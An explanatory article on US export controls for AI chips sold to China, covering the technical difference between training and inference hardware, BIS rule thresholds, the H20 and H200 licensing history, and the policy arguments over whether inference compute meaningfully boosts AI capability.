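# Reasoning models and the case for controlling exports of AI inference chips

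## How US export rules came to separate training chips from inference chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants or refuses the licences. It aimed the rules mainly at training the most capable AI models and chose its technical limits for that purpose. A chip could stay under those limits and still be very good at running trained models. Nvidia, the largest American designer of AI chips, built such a chip, the H20, for Chinese buyers. Somala's *Ban the H20* cites an industry estimate that Nvidia produced more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. Analysts now disagree over whether the US should let China buy such chips at all.

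### Training and inference

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The model makes predictions on huge quantities of text, a procedure called backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the errors, and each parameter is then adjusted slightly. Training also includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Inference means running the model to produce output. Most people encounter it when a chatbot answers them, but reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored.

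Training and inference place different demands on a chip. Training speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, because the chip processes thousands of words at once and can use each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. Training the largest models also takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips (the interconnect) matters a great deal.

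Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the prompt. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can process all its tokens in parallel. Prefill speed therefore depends heavily on how fast the chip can do arithmetic, much as training speed does. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, but it does only a little arithmetic with each one. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, therefore usually limits decode speed.

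If a model has 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and uses all of them for every token, the chip must read about 70 gigabytes (GB) per token. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes (4,000 GB) a second, so for a single user it can produce at most 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57 tokens a second. The H100, the much more powerful Nvidia chip that the US does not let China buy freely, reads about 3.4 terabytes a second, so it is limited to about 49 tokens a second.

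The H20's 18% lead accounts for most of the 20% advantage in peak token speed that Somala reports for it when it handles few requests at a time. The H20 leads even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, so at 49 tokens a second the H100 would be using well under 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

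Commercial services, however, group requests from many users into batches, so that one pass through the parameters yields a token for every user in the batch. The chip reads the parameters from memory once for the whole batch, but the arithmetic grows with each user. With the 70-billion-parameter model, arithmetic becomes the limit at around 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and around 290 on the H100. Beyond about 290 users, the H100 is far faster.

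| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | about 3.4 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 296 | 1,979 |
| Most tokens a second, one user | about 57 | about 49 |
| Users at which arithmetic becomes the limit | about 37 | about 290 |
| Most tokens a second, all users together | about 2,100 | about 14,100 |

The bottom two rows are too favorable to the H100 because they leave out the key-value cache, a record of every earlier token in the conversation that the chip reads each time it generates a new one. Batching lets users share each read of the parameters, but each user has a separate cache that the chip must also read. The caches take up memory too. With the 70 GB model loaded, a single H20 has 26 GB left for them and a single H100 has 10 GB, so operators who want large batches have to spread the model over several chips.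 Long conversations and long chains of reasoning enlarge each cache, which reduces the batch size and pushes the work back towards the memory limit. Somala estimates that chips use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity while generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training.

Software can make arithmetic the bottleneck again. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for short and medium conversations by designing a form of the cache that takes over 90% less memory. So the claim that the H20 beats the H100 at inference is true for small batches and long texts, but not for a busy service answering short questions.

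### What the rules measured

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its original limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two thresholds. The first was met if the number of operations it performed per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, reached 4,800. The second applied to the chip's interconnect. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), by the law firm Arent Fox, gives it as 600 gigabytes per second to or from chips "other than volatile memories". Volatile memory is the working memory that a chip reads during decode, so BIS had considered the traffic between a chip and its memory at least enough to exclude it.

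The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could comply by staying under one of them. It sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links between chips but computing performance largely unchanged. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and changed the criteria. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, as Fierce Electronics reported at the time.

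The 2023 version dropped the interconnect line from the main chip entry and put two measures in its place. Total processing performance (TPP) is the arithmetic measure in tidier form:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

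Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit by ordering a larger number of smaller chips that would add up to the same power. The two measures combine into these tiers for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China in 2023 |
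|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | exporter may notify BIS and ship if it does not object within 25 days |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | exporter may notify BIS and ship if it does not object within 25 days |

None of these tiers involves memory bandwidth or memory size. The omission fits the stated purpose. BIS titled this part of the rule a revision "to ensure ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] for AI training are controlled", and it asked the public how to spare chips that raised no concern about training large systems. BIS also considered the running of models to some extent, since it cited China's use of chips in the "development and deployment" of AI models when it explained the danger. But it wrote no exemption for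 inference chips. The entry covers processors of every kind, regardless of use, and inference chips escaped control only because the tiers did not measure the property that makes them good at inference.

The H20 falls just inside the gap. Nvidia rates it at about 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9. Chips with a TPP below 2,400 and a performance density below 3.2 fall in none of the four tiers. Nvidia could have made the H20 only a little over 1% faster before having to notify BIS.

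Within weeks of the 2023 rule, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis described the H20 and two smaller chips and said Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. The same article is an early source for the claim that one of the new chips ran language models over 20% faster than the H100. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has since proposed new control parameters, puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the TPP threshold, using the lowest threshold of 1,600.

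The gap was also likely to widen. By Somala's figures, arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown about 1.6-fold. A chip that a TPP limit holds several generations behind in arithmetic speed can therefore stay much closer to current chips in memory bandwidth.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The controls applied to HBM stacks sold separately, which Chinese chipmakers would need for their own chips, but did not cover finished processors that already contained the memory. For a few months, Chinese companies faced a ban on the memory itself but could still buy an H20 containing 96 GB of it.

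### Licences for the H20 and H200

The Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the parameters of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

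By then the administration had dealt with the H20 directly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a rule, that the chip needed a licence for China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. This was a departure because memory bandwidth could now trigger a licence requirement for a processor. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, so sales could in principle resume, but the requirement stayed in place. In October 2025, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* still described the H20 as needing a licence and having received approval only in limited quantities.

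The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. A published rule for processors finally included a memory bandwidth limit, but a generous one. A chip at the bandwidth limit could generate about 93 tokens a second for a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model, against 57 for the H20. The TPP limit is nearly nine times the H20's TPP.

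Under the rule, an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay orders from US customers, and shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. Buyers must screen remote users of the chips, and BIS specified that this requirement covers both "AI model training and inference". A presidential proclamation added a 25% tariff on the H200 and MI325X as they pass through the US for testing, which works as an export fee.

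*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, put the cap at up to 850,000 H200s, or nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents with AMD's chips included. That is about twice what its analysts expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. They also doubted that BIS could enforce the conditions, since chips can change hands once they are in China and cloud customers can access them from anywhere.

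Approvals have been close to that volume. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies applied to sell. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and a total of 300,000 AMD chips for four buyers.

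The AMD figure is hard to reconcile with the cap. CNAS estimated that AMD's MI325X sales to date were equivalent to only 97,000 H200s, and half of the American share of that would be far below 300,000. The licences may cover other AMD models, or they may authorise many more chips than could lawfully ship.

The records date from May and are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they do not establish that any chips arrived. Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping the H200 to China despite holding some licences. Beijing has also been an obstacle. In January, Chinese customs officers reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary.

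### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

Throughout this period, a Chinese company could avoid the shipping rules by renting chips abroad. BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy chips that China could not and let a Chinese customer use them from Beijing. BIS acted against this with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits.

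The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule counts computing power across linked data centres, so an operator cannot split a customer's work between connected sites to stay under the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

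Twelve million TPP is equivalent to only about 760 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model in 2024, and the largest American training clusters are many times bigger. A threshold this low will affect many customers who only want to run models. But it still measures arithmetic performance, and the control covers only chips that exceed the TPP and density limits. Based on its specifications, the H20 appears to fall outside the control.

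BIS described the rule's aim inconsistently. In the summary, it wrote of undermining the ability of companies from countries of concern to "train" advanced models. In the background section, it wrote of computing power that "can be used for training or running" them, and tied both uses to weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The second wording is much closer to what critics of the inference gap have been asking for, but it is part of the explanation and changes none of the chip limits.

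BIS also explicitly exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each visitor, from the new control's licence requirement, because it judged that they "do not pose the same national security threat". Serving recommendations is inference on a vast scale, so whether inference needs a licence under this control depends on what the customer uses it for. A data centre operator can rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese retailer for ranking its products without a licence under this control, but needs one to rent the same chips to a Chinese company for running a chatbot.

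## The positions on selling inference chips to China

Most of the argument over inference chips took place in 2025 and concerned the H20. Both sides made new arguments each time the chip's legal status changed that year. The H200, which is good at training as well as inference, later complicated the dispute.

### The case for control

IFP published a detailed argument for export controls, *The H20 Problem*, in April 2025, shortly before Nvidia disclosed that the H20 now needed a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, or roughly $12,000 a chip. IFP warned that the order would more than double the number of H20s in China, and estimated that it was over six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster, then the largest in the world.

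That comparison is by number of chips. If the roughly 200,000 chips in Colossus were all H100s, the Chinese order would have had slightly less total arithmetic speed than Colossus but about seven and a half times its memory bandwidth. How alarming the order looks therefore depends on how much memory bandwidth matters, and IFP thought it had come to matter a great deal.

IFP argued that inference had played little part in developing frontier models when BIS wrote its controls. Since then, developers had begun using models to generate synthetic training data for other models, come to rely more on reinforcement learning, and built reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and tend to do better when they can write more. All of this takes a great deal of inference, which the H20 does well.

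IFP also argued that sales to China left fewer chips for other buyers, because demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, up from $230 billion the year before. If Nvidia dropped the Chinese order, its manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, could use the same capacity to make H100s or newer chips for American and allied companies.

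In January 2026, Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS applied this reasoning to the H200. TSMC's chief executive had said its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and SK Hynix, which controls roughly 60% of the high-bandwidth memory market, had sold out for the year. Egan and Sanders therefore doubted that any exporter could credibly certify, as the new rule required, that shipments to China would not delay American orders.

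IFP thought the H20 order was probably already illegal, because a separate BIS rule forbids exports of such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain performance. IFP estimated that the buyers could have complied only by spreading the chips over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 H20s in each, which would have been very inefficient.

For the longer term, IFP suggested two possible rules. BIS could restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory of a kind it already controls separately, which would reuse existing definitions. Alternatively, BIS could add a limit on memory bandwidth alongside those on TPP and performance density, which would be easier to adjust as chips improve. The January 2026 rule included a bandwidth limit, though a generous one.

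Somala went further into how inference might lead to better models, and described three routes:

- **Reasoning models.** A reasoning model can write solutions good enough to train on. Developers use them to improve a base model, turn that into a stronger reasoning model, and have it write better solutions still.
- **Agents.** AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as web search and code execution. They need inference for as long as they run, and some continue to learn from their results through reinforcement learning.
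- **Automated research.** Research agents propose new model designs and training methods and learn from the experiments. A developer with more inference capacity can run more agents at once and explore more ideas, and each discovery can improve the next agents.

Somala thought that even a small early advantage in inference capacity could compound into a decisive one through automated research. But automated research also needs training compute to run the experiments that AI agents propose, so a country with only inference chips would have little capacity to test the agents' ideas.

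Somala also urged the US to act early. A chip one generation old might still deliver 60–70% of a current chip's inference performance, so anything China bought before a ban would stay useful for years. China already has large stocks of older Nvidia chips, which also limits what a ban can achieve. Somala accepted that China's inference capacity would keep growing despite restrictions on the newest hardware.

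Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, was more concerned with how controls affect a country's AI industry as a whole. About a week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he and Sihao Huang, a writer on Chinese AI policy, argued that export controls have difficulty stopping any single training run. But AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power for deployment (running models for users), so a chip shortage raises costs across the industry and leaves less capacity for synthetic data and for improving models. Heim and Huang expected the security benefits to vary by use. Mass surveillance requires a lot of inference, so a shortage could hamper it, while an application with a single user needs too little for controls to matter much.

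In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson*, published in early February 2025, Heim and Ashley Lin called restrictions on chips like the H20 "vital" because deployment was becoming more important for capabilities. They disagreed with Somala about what DeepSeek's low prices meant. Somala took R1's roughly 27-fold cost advantage over o1 as a sign of efficiency that could outweigh even a 15-fold shortage of hardware. Lin and Heim were unsure that DeepSeek had any advantage, since some analysts suspected that its profit margins were thin. They also pointed out that American companies could apply the same discoveries to many more chips.

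Egan (2025) of CNAS, which takes no institutional positions, wrote in *Global Compute and National Security* that the strategic benefits of AI depend on how well and how widely a country deploys it. Reasoning for longer and running more copies of a model both take more computing power. Laboratories also use their best models internally before release to run experiments and help design the next generation. Egan expected this cycle to give countries with the most computing power a self-reinforcing advantage.

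With the H200, CNAS's argument again put more emphasis on training. Egan and Sanders wrote in 2026 that the permitted exports would be enough "to train models matching or exceeding current American frontier models". They added, as the earlier report had not, that if American computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed, the American lead would still widen, so the sales would do less harm than their size suggests.

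### The case for selling

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought Nvidia and the administration were defending H20 sales badly and tried to make a better case. His *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* begins with how Beijing understood the original controls. The controls aimed narrowly to slow China's development of frontier models, and American officials repeatedly denied wanting to hold back the Chinese economy. China resented the controls but adapted to them. It set out to build its own frontier AI industry, and its "AI+" plans concentrate on using AI throughout the economy, which takes few training chips but many inference chips.

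A ban on inference chips would directly disrupt those plans. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder what Washington would restrict next. Leicht suggests chips for advanced manufacturing, access to American models, and electrical infrastructure. Leicht thinks AI deployment is becoming too hard to separate from the rest of the economy, so the US can either keep its controls narrow or accept that it is trying to limit Chinese growth.

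Leicht sees good reasons for the US to keep export controls narrow. The US leads in both models and chips, and the competition has so far been mostly commercial, with relatively little secrecy or military control. If Beijing came to believe that Washington wanted to stop it from using AI, it might sabotage American projects, start a state-run AI programme, speed up its plans for Taiwan, or restrict exports of rare earths and older types of chip. Leicht thinks China would probably do something, but does not claim to know which of these responses is likely.

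There is some evidence that such pressure works. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) attributes the Trump administration's milder technology policy to its alarm at Chinese controls on rare earths. Bresnick thinks the US may be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability, which is roughly the trade that Leicht defends.

The weaker part of Leicht's argument is the claim that a ban would be a clear break with the past. When BIS tightened the rules in 2023, it had already cited China's deployment of AI models as well as their development. The Chinese government had also warned companies against using the H20. An American refusal to sell a chip is less obviously likely to provoke a crisis if Beijing discourages companies from buying it. Leicht acknowledges the warnings but blames them partly on US policy reversals, and thinks a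 firm commitment to inference exports might still repair the damage.

Leicht also concedes that the distinction between training and inference has blurred. Buyers can use H20s to improve models through reinforcement learning, adapt them to particular tasks and get better answers from those models. But Leicht maintains that a country able to import only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model with them.

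Supporters of control reply that China has other chips, including smuggled ones suited to training, and that every H20 that takes over inference work frees more of them for training. On this view, the US should limit China's total computing power and pay less attention to what each chip does best. Leicht accepts that this policy would be coherent, but thinks Beijing would see it as an attack on economic growth, however carefully Washington described it.

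Leicht is most troubled by the objection that selling H20s to China would help it export its own chips. China is unlikely to sell many AI chips abroad while its own companies are short of them. H20s would ease that shortage and free comparable Huawei chips for export. Those chips would compete with the American products that the administration wants other countries to adopt. Partly for this reason, Leicht stops short of recommending the sales.

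### Whether sales keep China dependent

Nvidia and the Trump administration argue that Chinese developers who work with American chips will keep needing them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made this argument on CNBC in July 2025. He wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", while offering only America's "fourth best" products, Rabello reported in *Lutnick* (2025). According to Newsio, he also said that the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own", so the US had to stay one step ahead.

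Such a policy would permit sales of better chips as Chinese chips improved. The Asia Society describes a similar sliding scale, with safeguards, as an alternative to banning all these chips or keeping the current thresholds.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was concerned above all with developers. Fortune (2025) quotes Huang calling it a mistake "to not have those researchers build AI on American technology" and lamenting that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Patel asked why this would matter when such models can run on any company's chips. Huang replied that DeepSeek might design future models around Huawei's hardware, which would put the US at a disadvantage.

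Leicht makes a more modest version of this argument. Chinese chip production will eventually meet domestic demand whatever the US does, so exports can matter only for the few years before then. But if Chinese companies use Nvidia chips during those years, they will be slower to develop models, software and domestic chips that work closely together. Leicht tends to think this delay is worth more than the inference China would gain, because AI deployment is not yet very valuable.

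Nvidia has a large financial interest in selling chips to China. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts Nvidia's H20 revenue in 2024 at $12–15 billion and reports a $5.5 billion write-off after the April 2025 licence requirement. Even with Beijing restricting imports, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government also earns tariff revenue from H200 sales. These interests are a reason to look for evidence on the dependence argument beyond the statements of Nvidia and the administration, but they do not refute the argument.

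In *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, published in Just Security in September 2025, Egan replied to this argument. Egan grants that there is some lock-in, because Nvidia has spent nearly two decades building CUDA, the software platform developers use to program its chips, and engineers who have built on it are reluctant to leave. But Egan compares a chip to a generator, whose manufacturer cannot control what the owner powers with it or stop the owner from replacing it later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both once relied on Nvidia chips and moved most of their work to other chips, even though they faced none of the political pressure to switch that Chinese companies do.

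Egan prefers renting computing power to Chinese customers over selling them chips, because the US could then keep some influence over how it is used. Leicht also likes the idea but doubts that it would satisfy the Chinese government, because the US could cut off the service at any time. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since made renting harder with its November 2026 rule on remote access, although the rule does not appear to cover H20s.

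Other critics say Beijing would never permit lasting dependence. CNAS (2025) pointed to a "decades-old policy of replacing U.S. vendors" with Chinese ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation, in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, called the idea of keeping China hooked "fanciful". CNAS had published the opposite view in 2023, when *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* argued that cutting off advanced chips would sacrifice long-term leverage over Chinese AI and speed up China's efforts to make its own.

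Events since then fit both accounts. Brookings reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, much as Huang had feared. It also reported that China was keeping American chips out, partly to develop its own industry and partly because the US government had changed its policy on the H20 so often. China would want to develop its own industry even without controls, which supports the critics, but the controls helped to create the second motive, which supports Huang.

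Beijing has allowed some Nvidia sales since Brookings concluded that the US had lost the Chinese market. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more are in Hong Kong but have not yet been allowed into the mainland.

Supporters of control also reply that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. IFP expected it to make only about a million Ascend 910C chips from stockpiled parts, each with about 60% of an H100's inference performance. In a shortage that severe, Chinese companies would buy every usable chip Huawei could make, even if they could also buy Nvidia's. American sales would add to China's computing power without taking customers from Huawei.

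Huang's point about developers could still hold despite the shortage. Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, engineers with access to Nvidia chips may still choose to write their software for CUDA, and Huawei's software would improve more slowly without them. But the shortage does weaken Leicht's worry about exports, because China would have few Huawei chips to spare until it had met demand at home. American sales would at first mostly increase Chinese computing power and only later free Huawei chips for export.

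### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions. One is how much inference compute improves a model's capabilities. The arguments from IFP and Somala work only if a country with many inference chips and few training chips could make substantially better models. For Leicht's distinction to hold, such a country would still have to fall well short of the frontier.

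The other question is whether more inference chips would give China economic or military advantages that American controls could deny it. Leicht doubts that present-day deployment is worth much and expects Chinese factories to meet demand within a few years. Heim and Egan think large-scale deployment is already an important source of power and that a chip shortage can limit that deployment.

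## How much capability inference compute buys

A country with many inference chips and few training chips can use its inference chips to improve its models in two ways. It can use more computation on each task after training, which researchers call test-time compute. It can also use inference to generate training data for the next model.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can use inference compute to reason for longer or to attempt a task several times. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call these sequential and parallel scaling. With sequential scaling, the model can build on its earlier steps and correct them. Repeated attempts produce separate answers, and a person or an automated method then has to choose among them.

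Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time and a computer can check the answers. The chance that k attempts all fail is 0.98^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 18% with 10 attempts and 87% with 100. The model itself is no better, but the user has paid for 100 answers instead of one.

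The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and the 2% success rate applies to this particular task. If the model always solves 2% of tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts don't help.

The gain also depends on recognising the right answer. Tests can check a computer program, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan. Someone who picks at random from 100 unchecked answers has the same 2% chance of being right as with a single attempt. Picking the most common answer helps only if the correct answer is the most common one.

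An imperfect checker caps the gain from more attempts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. It will accept 20 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 29% of the time, and more attempts do not raise that percentage. Developers can train a model to do the checking, but Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that such models are expensive and often overfit, learning quirks of their training examples.

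Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which predates reasoning models, estimates that when answers are easy to check, repeated attempts can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training compute, but they take a million times as much inference compute. When answers are hard to check, it estimates that repeated attempts can replace only a tenfold increase, using about 28 times as much inference compute.

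Repeated attempts also work well on poorly connected hardware, because each attempt can run on a separate group of chips that never needs to communicate with the others.

### How much training compute it can replace

The research group Epoch AI estimated that a model without reasoning would need about nine times the compute OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4o to match OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Pre-training is the text-prediction stage that comes before reinforcement learning. The estimate is rough because OpenAI does not publish its training compute, and it applies to only one benchmark, whose questions have clear right answers.

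Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared many more models, using public benchmark results and estimates of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models at one level of training compute needed about 111,000 output tokens, while those with a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million. The article estimates that offsetting a tenfold reduction in training compute takes 25 times as much inference, although these token counts imply about 14 times.

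Either figure is close to a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Under this rule, ten times the inference is worth about five times the pre-training.

Counting tokens probably makes inference look less efficient than it is. Models trained with less compute are often smaller, so they use less compute per token. However, the models in the comparison also differ in age and training method, which may explain some of the gap.

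Inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off as models use more tokens, and that models with more training compute do better at any given token budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and gained five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more.

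So inference chips could plausibly make up for a tenfold shortage of training compute on tasks like these, but probably not for a hundredfold one. That gives some support to Leicht's view that a country with only H20s would fall behind the frontier. But Ruiloba Portilla's analysis leaves out repeated attempts, which take the least compute to make up a large gap when a computer can check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla also found that newer models can usually use more tokens before their scores level off, though the data were too sparse to show whether the exchange rate is changing.

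In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI used the same trade-off to work out how a developer should divide its compute between training and inference. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, and can offset a tenfold cut in one with a tenfold increase in the other. It can then get the same performance with 10 units of each, or 20 in total instead of 101. In general, if β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, total compute is lowest when training's share is α ÷ (α + β). At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, α is 1.4 and β is 1, so training should get about 58% of the compute.

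Epoch AI assumed that developers can move compute freely between training and inference. A Chinese company with a large stock of H20s could not use them efficiently for training, because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. It would therefore do more inference than is optimal under Epoch AI's formula and pay more for the same performance. Inference chips would still help the company, but less than a mix of chips that costs the same.

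### Inference inside training

Researchers call each attempt in reinforcement learning a rollout. The steps of the process place different demands on hardware:

| Step | Type of computation | Fast links needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generate rollouts | Inference | Only among the few chips that hold one copy of the model |
| Score them | Running tests, or inference if a model is the judge | No, or only within one copy of the judge |
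| Update the parameters | Training | Yes, across all the chips that share the update |
| Send the new parameters to the chips generating rollouts | Data transfer | Usually not |

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. Training on that token takes about six, two to process it again and four for backpropagation. If the developer trains once on every rollout, generation therefore accounts for two of every eight operations, or 25%.

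The model learns nothing from some rollouts. A common method generates a group of attempts at each task and rewards those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and none is rewarded. For a task that the model solves 2% of the time, 82% of groups of ten will contain no success. If the developer discards those groups, generation's share of the total arithmetic rises to about 65%.

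Generation takes an even larger share of chip time. If chips use 10% of their arithmetic capacity during generation and 40% during training, in line with Somala's estimates, generation takes 57% of chip time if the developer uses every rollout and 88% if it discards the failed groups. These shares are calculated rather than measured, and they change with task difficulty and the method. But they support IFP's claim that inference has become a large part of developing a model.

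To train on synthetic data, a developer has a model write many solutions, uses a checker to remove the bad ones, and trains a new model on the rest. Only the last step needs a large, tightly connected cluster. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, suggests that developers could also use inference to write and repeatedly edit essays, or to remove poor documents from existing training data. But Ord expects the method to work best in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results.

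In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that compute for this kind of reinforcement learning would catch up with that of the largest training runs as early as 2026, after which its growth would slow to about fourfold a year. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, only four months after releasing o1. DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 operations for R1's, at a cost of roughly $1 million. The largest complete training runs at the time used more than 10^26, about 170 times as much. If compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months.

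By July 2025, when it released Grok 4, xAI had reportedly already spent about as much compute on the model's reinforcement learning as on its pre-training. Toby Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning used around 10^26 operations, but thinks it did not improve performance much because the method is inefficient. Josh You had also warned that developers might run short of difficult tasks to train on.

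The H20 could handle runs of this size. At 10% of their 16-bit arithmetic capacity, 10,000 H20s would need about seven weeks to perform as many operations as R1's reasoning training. At the same rate, a million H20s, fewer than Chinese companies ordered in early 2025, would need about 11 weeks to match Grok 4's reasoning training. But the companies also need those chips to serve customers, and would do better to run the parameter updates on faster chips.

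### Whether the gains last

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference inside training. Each weakens the case for exempting inference chips, but for a different reason.

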